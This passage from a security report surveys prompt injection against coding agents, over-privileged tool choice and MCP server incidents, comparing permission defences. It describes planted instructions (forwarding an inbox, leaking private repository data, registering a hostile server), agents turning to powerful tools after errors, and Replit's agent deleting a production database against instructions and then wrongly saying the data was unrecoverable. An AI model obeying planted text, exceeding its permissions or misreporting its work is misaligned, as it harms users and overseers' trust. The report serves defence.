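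*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five recent models, using simulated tools, on 43 instructions to AI agents that real people had hidden on GitHub. Each model received each instruction once. Four models never carried one out. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight of the 43 cases (19%).

Luna was only one of five models, but its result matters because small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that process every new bug report on a project. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the safe models, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, so planted text could stop an agent's legitimate work without taking control of it. Removing hidden comments before the agent read the page stopped all the attacks, but would also remove hidden instructions that a project's owners had written for good reasons.

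The attacks on GitHub show that an up-to-date large model gives real protection against the attacks now in circulation, though a determined attacker might write more sophisticated ones for a valuable target. This protection depends on how the model tends to behave, so switching to a cheaper model can remove it even if the tool server and its permissions stay the same.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

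An agent can also use more privilege than it needs when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, created ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios, to measure this. In one scenario, the user wants to record a new manager for an employee, and any of six tools can complete the task. Three make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three are more powerful and bypass that system, for example by writing directly to the database.

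The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. The test counts how often an agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents used powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of powerful tools. After such training, one small model did much better on a test of harmful requests, but its rate of powerful tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

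In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", to each tool's description and ran the same scenarios on eight models. The label reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while an irrelevant label about response times did not help.

On most models, the label alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then turned to a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. ToolPrivBench does not count this as excessive, so its main score understates the problem. Combining the label with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

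That still leaves nearly half of the scenarios, and the labels have to come from a trusted source because a malicious server could describe its own tools as harmless. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, instead trained agents to avoid unnecessary authority and reduced such events by 6.99 percentage points on 400 tasks. Neither paper presents its method as a replacement for enforced limits, which prevent an agent from choosing a powerful tool that the system has withheld, whatever its training.

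### Permissions for each task

AgentBound's permissions apply to a server for as long as it runs, even if the current request needs few of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists narrower limits. A system can restrict which tools the agent sees, which of them it may use at the current step, which values a call may contain, how much data a call returns, and what the agent may pass to a helper agent.

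*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared limiting permissions by role with limiting them by task. It used 600 invented task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the permissions the task needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email.

Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by the risk of each permission. Adding a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised this to 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly withheld permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake on 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Noyan had decided in advance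 that a usable system should make this mistake on fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model achieved that at any setting tested.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a system that finds which permissions an agent needs by removing tools and measuring whether the agent can still complete its task. The system reduced the permissions of each role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The measured damage an agent could do fell to 15.9% of what full access would allow.

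A task may not have a single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that either of two permissions can be enough for a task, even when neither can be narrowed and neither includes the other. For instance, an agent could look up a meeting time in the user's calendar or in the invitation in their mailbox. The set of necessary privileges, N, then has two possible values, and someone has to judge which access is less dangerous.

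### Permissions for each call

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and the values in the call. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email:

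1. At first, the rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
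4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The planted text might also trick the model that writes the rules into proposing permission to send email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions by a fixed procedure, to check whether a change to the rules would allow anything new. If so, the user or an automatic setting has to approve the change. In the researchers' tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

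Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of these tests used the older model GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

The main tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every added permission. The approval step therefore gave no protection there, and the low attack rates depended on the rule-writing model seldom proposing a harmful permission. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded, but few users would be that careful on every task.

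*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that planted text may cause the system to loosen them. The May 2026 version of Progent, published later, requires approval to loosen rules, which helps only if the approver notices the problem. Progent also does not stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells the user. If a user installs it as a go-between for MCP servers, it does not check the agent's built-in tools.

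In CaMeL, which Google Research released in 2025, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a program that sets out the steps, so text that the agent reads later cannot add steps. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks that source before a call runs. Shi, He and colleagues point out that developers have to change the agent's internal design to use CaMeL, whereas Progent sits between the agent and its tools.

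### The cost in completed work

Sharma and colleagues tested both systems and three others on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Permission Assistant predicts from the user's request whether to allow each call. AC4A writes an access policy once, at the start of a task. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared.

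The researchers' software generated calls that each task needed and calls that it did not, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. An unnecessary payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at the user's own data. They also ran the tasks without attacks, with and without each defence, to measure how much each defence reduced the work completed. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls.

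| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Benchmark attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

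Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but agents completed about 35 percentage points less work under AC4A and no less under Progent. Strict limits therefore need not make an agent much less useful. A list of permitted tool names would have left 36% of unneeded access open, and the four research systems block much more of it by also checking the values in a call. Auto mode, the only one of the five systems already in a widely used product, was not much stricter than such a list.

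In the rent task, CaMeL blocked the correct change to 1,200, presumably because the new amount came from a file that might contain planted text. Progent allowed the correct change but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero. Permission Assistant allowed the correct change and blocked the change to zero.

The order of the first four defences is uncertain because their margins of error for unneeded access overlap. In 73% of the tests, the benchmark could not confirm whether a call was necessary, so the researchers had to judge this themselves. The drop of about 22 points in task completion with CaMeL also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agent and planner, the drop was about 4 points, although that agent completed fewer tasks to begin with.

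AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on the researchers' agent, even without a defence, so they could show which harmful calls each defence would permit, but not that a stricter defence stopped an attack that a looser one let through. Many older benchmarks probably have the same problem. Progent's reduction in attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% would be hard to reproduce with a current model because so few attacks would succeed even without Progent.

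### Isolation and access control compared

Containers and rules for individual calls cover different failures, but researchers have rarely tested them together. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers in July 2026, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of the eleven compared the two approaches on a shared set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues later compared several access control systems but no containers, so no one has yet measured how much protection each approach adds to the other.

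Several systems in the survey address weaknesses that AgentBound leaves. IsolateGPT makes an agent's third-party components communicate through controlled interfaces, which could prevent one server from quietly influencing another. It slowed most tested queries by less than 30%. PORTICO withdraws a permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it is finished, so permissions do not build up over a long session. Open Agent Passport checks calls before they run, and a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised the checking software.

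Other studies in the survey suggest caution in writing such policies. One tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. This result favours systems such as AgentBound and Progent, which block everything that a rule does not allow. But every enforcement system in the survey relies on the policy's author being honest, and none deals with mistakes in the policy.

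Even a correct policy can permit an action that the user does not want at that moment. In one of the surveyed studies, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases, and its permissions allowed all of those actions.

Undoing an agent's actions helps with some of these mistakes. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions so that it can reverse them together, which worked every time in its developers' own tests. The sandbox could restore an overwritten README file, but it could not recall an email that a mail server had already sent.

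## Incidents and disclosed flaws in deployed tool servers

By November 2026, attackers had broken into at least two companies in incidents that involved the companies' tool servers, and a malicious server had secretly copied its users' email. Researchers have also reported serious flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Timelines of "MCP breaches" often list these flaws alongside confirmed attacks, even though the flaws may have harmed no one.

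### Mittwald's stolen session tokens

Mittwald, a German web host used mainly by web agencies, ran a remote server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting. According to *mittwald*, a page in Anthropic's connector directory, the server's tools covered databases, mail addresses, domain settings, backups, API tokens and SSH users (accounts for logging in to a machine remotely).

Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published the company's report on 7 November 2026. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) sets out the report's timeline. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off. By 6 November it had examined 56 compromised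 customer projects and found no others.

The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues at login to keep the user logged in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, with the owner's rights and without a password or second factor. An agency's token could give access to the websites of all its clients. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that the company tells affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the full loss is not public.

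These broad rights are surprising, because Mittwald's *MCP Integration* describes tokens that expire and are limited to specific permissions. The client application may have received one of these limited tokens, while the server used a different token, for a session with the customer's full rights, to carry out requests. By 13 November Mittwald had not described the flaw in enough detail to confirm or rule this out. The same documentation states that destructive operations require confirmation, but a confirmation step in an assistant does not stop someone who uses a stolen token directly.

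Restricting each token to one project or to read-only access would have reduced the damage, and KIberblick advises users of similar services to look for such options. Permission to create new credentials calls for particular caution because an attacker who adds an SSH user can still get in after the host revokes the token, so Mittwald's customers had to check for SSH users they had not created. Running the server in a container would have changed little, since the server needed the customers' tokens and a connection to the hosting system to work.

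It was also unclear whether the flaw originated in Mittwald's own code or in an MCP library. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five flaws, published on 20 October, in the official TypeScript library. One of them can send one client application's replies to another. The attacker's first test came a day later, but Mittwald had not named a library, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that Mittwald gave no other evidence and that conventional scripts are also fast. Attackers returned in the night before 12 November through a flaw in the company's website, so the second attack adds no evidence about tool servers.

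### Chainstack's administrator server

Chainstack runs infrastructure for blockchain applications. Its development environment included a tool server that required no login and had administrator rights over the whole cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reported in November 2026 that an attacker entered through the test environment and later queried a production database. Some customers' names and email addresses may have leaked.

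Several credentials connected the two environments. The attacker compromised machine identities, which programs use to log in to one another, and some of these worked in parts of production. A key for the company's private network then gave access to the database.

The server ran in a development environment, but its privileges helped open a path to real customers' data. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out of the server. Narrower rights would have limited what anyone who got past it could do, and identities that worked only in development could have kept the intrusion out of production.

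### The malicious postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. The npm package postmark-mcp, which Postmark did not publish, let agents send mail through the service. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added a hidden outside recipient to every message. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the mail that reached this recipient. In a report relayed by CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

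The size of the loss is uncertain. Techzine writes that the copying went on for months, but the malicious version dates from September, the same month Koi reported it. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi equated these with "1,500 weekly compromised installations", according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, but automated downloads inflate such counts, and some downloads may have been earlier versions.

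The server needed a Postmark credential and permission to email any recipient, and the malicious version used only those. The hidden copy went out through Postmark with the original message, so even a strict network allow-list would not have stopped it. Progent would not have blocked it either, because the agent's call contained the correct recipients and the server added the extra one afterwards.

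A useful limit therefore had to apply downstream of the server, for example in a mail account that could send only to approved addresses. That would work for a company that emails its own staff, but hardly for one that sends invoices to new customers.

Users could also have avoided the change by pinning postmark-mcp to a version they had checked, because the malicious line was in that package. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers still downloaded new versions of the outside packages they relied on. To stop a similar change in an outside package, users have to pin the versions of those packages too.

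The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. Copies already installed kept working, so Koi told users to remove them and replace any exposed credentials.

### Attacks on decoy servers

Wiz set up decoy AI systems and recorded the attacks on them. Some decoys imitated tool servers, and others imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many language models and often holds the keys for them. Wiz observed credential theft, command execution, prompt injection and cryptomining (using someone else's machine to earn cryptocurrency), according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (September 2026).

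These attacks were real, but nobody lost data because the decoys had no customers and their credentials protected nothing. The attacks show that attackers already look for exposed AI systems and know several ways to profit from them. Because Wiz built the decoys to attract attackers, the results can't be used to estimate how often attacks on ordinary servers succeed.

Different attacks also require different limits. A login check would stop most strangers before they reached a tool. If one got in anyway, a server with few credentials would give them less to steal, and a cap on processor time would make cryptomining less profitable. Prompt injection can still work through a permitted tool if the injected text reaches an agent.

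### Losses without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

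The agent worked through Replit's own platform rather than an installed MCP server, but the same could happen through any MCP server with permission to delete from a database. Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to follow, and the agent's access still allowed the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development and production databases and build a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes. Separation is the stronger protection, since an agent writing code rarely needs to alter live records. A read-only login would also have prevented the deletion. Backups reduced the loss, but they would not have helped if the agent had published the records instead of deleting them.

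In June 2025, Asana, a project management service, found a bug in its own tool server. According to AuthZed, a company that sells authorization software, the bug could have let one organisation see another's projects and tasks. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* puts the number of affected customers at about 1,000 and lists the case under "Misconfiguration Exploitations", although the bug may have exposed data without anyone exploiting it.

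A server used by many organisations needs access to all their data, but each request needs only one organisation's data. If Asana's server had used a separate database login for each organisation, the database could have blocked a mistaken request for another organisation's data even when the server's own check failed.

### Smithery's over-privileged token

The remaining cases are flaws that researchers found before any known abuse. The largest was at Smithery, a registry that also hosts tool servers. Developers submit projects, which Smithery builds into container images and runs. In June 2025 researchers at GitGuardian found that the build system did not properly check which folder a project specified, so a malicious project could read files from the home folder of the account that ran the builds.

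One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company on which Smithery ran the servers. The build system needed the token to store finished images, but the token could also control 3,243 applications, mostly hosted tool servers but also parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. In the notation of excess privilege, N was access to the image store, and E included administrator access to nearly everything Smithery hosted.

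The researchers confirmed they could run a command as root on one server. They also recorded traffic to a server and found an API key that a client application had sent. An attacker could have used the same method to collect keys, most of them probably static, from thousands of customers.

Fly.io uses the same type of credential for its image store and for managing machines, and only the permissions of the identity behind the credential differ. This makes it easy to issue a token that is too powerful. The hosted servers ran in separate virtual machines, but this did not protect them from someone who could send commands to all of them through Fly.io's management system.

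Checking the folder setting would have fixed the original flaw. Even with the flaw, a token limited to the image store would have kept an attacker from directly controlling the machines, though the attacker might still have tampered with images. The safest design would build strangers' projects in a sandbox with no credentials and have a separate program store the result.

GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, so it overstated the impact when it wrote in its summary that the vulnerability "compromised thousands of AI servers".

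### A filesystem server that enforced its own limits

Anthropic publishes reference servers as examples for other developers. Its filesystem server lets a user name the folders an agent may work in, then checks each request against that list. The server process normally has the user's full access, as other local servers do.

In 2025 the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in those checks, CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110. One was an error in comparing folder names, and the other was unsafe handling of certain links. Together they allowed reading and writing outside the permitted folders, and the link flaw could also lead to running code. Version 2025.7.1 fixes both.

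The user had asked for a narrow limit, but only the program being confined enforced it. With a second limit set by the operating system, such as a container with a single mounted folder, both mistakes would have given access only to other files inside the container. Outer limits can fail too, as happened with the link flaw in Docker Sandboxes, but an attacker would then need a flaw in each layer.

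### Flaws that reached beyond the user's machine

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, a kind of bug report, and had an agent read it. The agent was connected to GitHub's tool server with a token that covered all its user's repositories. It copied private project details and salary information into a public pull request, a proposed change to a project. AuthZed includes this in a timeline of breaches, but Invariant Labs staged it as a demonstration.

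GitHub's server worked as intended, so the incident was a misuse of granted access. Running the server in a container would not have prevented it, because both the private data and the public page were on GitHub. A token limited to the one public repository would have left the agent with no private data to reveal.

Pluto Security found two flaws in the official tool server of CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software. The server had more than 142,000 npm downloads a month. The first was a command injection flaw that let an attacker run commands in the victim's build system, and Pluto Security gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The second, scored 8.3, let a website control the CircleCI account of a user who visited it. An attacker needed no credentials to exploit either flaw.

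Confining the server on the laptop would have done little about the first flaw, because the commands ran on CircleCI's side. The damage depended on which secrets the build system held and where it could connect. To prevent the second flaw, the server needed to refuse requests from web pages. A CircleCI token with fewer permissions would have limited what such a request could do.

### Write access to an agent's configuration

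Coding agents often read instruction files where a project's developers explain its conventions. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported that a planted instruction file could make a coding agent register a hostile tool server.

The consequence goes beyond a single bad tool call. Because local servers usually run outside the sandbox that confines an agent's commands, an agent that can edit the list of servers may be able to start a program with more access than it has itself. If G is the agent's own access and G′ is the access of a server it can register, its effective access is

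G ∪ G′

even if every limit on G works.

Limiting the agent to its project folder may not solve this, since some client applications read server settings from that folder. It is safer to make the configuration files read-only to the agent and have the client application ask the user before starting any new server. The confirmation request has to show the launch command and come from the client application, because a compromised agent could mislead the user about the change.

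### Why the cases cannot give rates

A case becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to a tool server and publishes it. Mittwald took eight days to notice an intruder in systems its own staff monitored. A user whose weather tool server copies their cloud key may never notice. If a thief uses the key months later, the cloud provider's records will show a valid key but may not show how it leaked.

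Published cases can therefore misrepresent even which causes are most common. Suppose malicious local servers cause 1,000 thefts and victims publish 0.5% of them, while attackers break into 10 hosting companies and half of those companies publish reports. Each cause then accounts for five published cases, although the thefts are a hundred times as common as the break-ins.

Researchers also bias the record because they tend to study popular products and open-source code, and companies that sell security products have a reason to publicise dramatic findings. Nobody knows how many tool servers are in use, so nobody can calculate the rate of incidents.

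None of the three confirmed attacks on real users described here depended on prompt injection. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a hijacked agent sends valid requests with its user's credentials, so an investigator may see nothing unusual in the server's log. Wiz's decoys did record attempts at prompt injection.

The cases are more useful for comparing defences. The table's last column gives a limit, if there is one, that would have reduced the loss even with the original mistake still in place.

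| Case | Status | Cause | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittwald | Confirmed attack | Flaw in a remote server that exposed session tokens | Tokens for single projects, without the right to create credentials |
| Chainstack | Confirmed attack | No login on a server with administrator rights | Narrow server rights and separate identities for development and production |
| postmark-mcp | Confirmed attack | Malicious update | Approved recipients at the mail service, or a pinned version |
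| Wiz's decoys | Attacks on decoys, no real loss | Exposed servers | Login checks, few credentials and a cap on processor time |
| Replit | No attacker | Agent deleted live data against instructions | A separate development database or a read-only login |
| Asana | No known attacker | Missing separation between organisations | A database login for each organisation |
| Smithery | Reported by researchers | Unchecked build setting and an over-privileged token | A token for the image store only, kept away from strangers' builds |
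| Filesystem server | Reported by researchers | Faulty folder checks | A container with only the permitted folder mounted |
| GitHub | Staged by researchers | Planted instructions and a broad token | A token for one repository |
| CircleCI | Reported by researchers | Command injection and acceptance of requests from websites | Fewer secrets in the build system and a narrower account token |
| Forever Security's finding | Reported by researchers | Planted instructions and a writable configuration | Read-only configuration and user approval of new servers |
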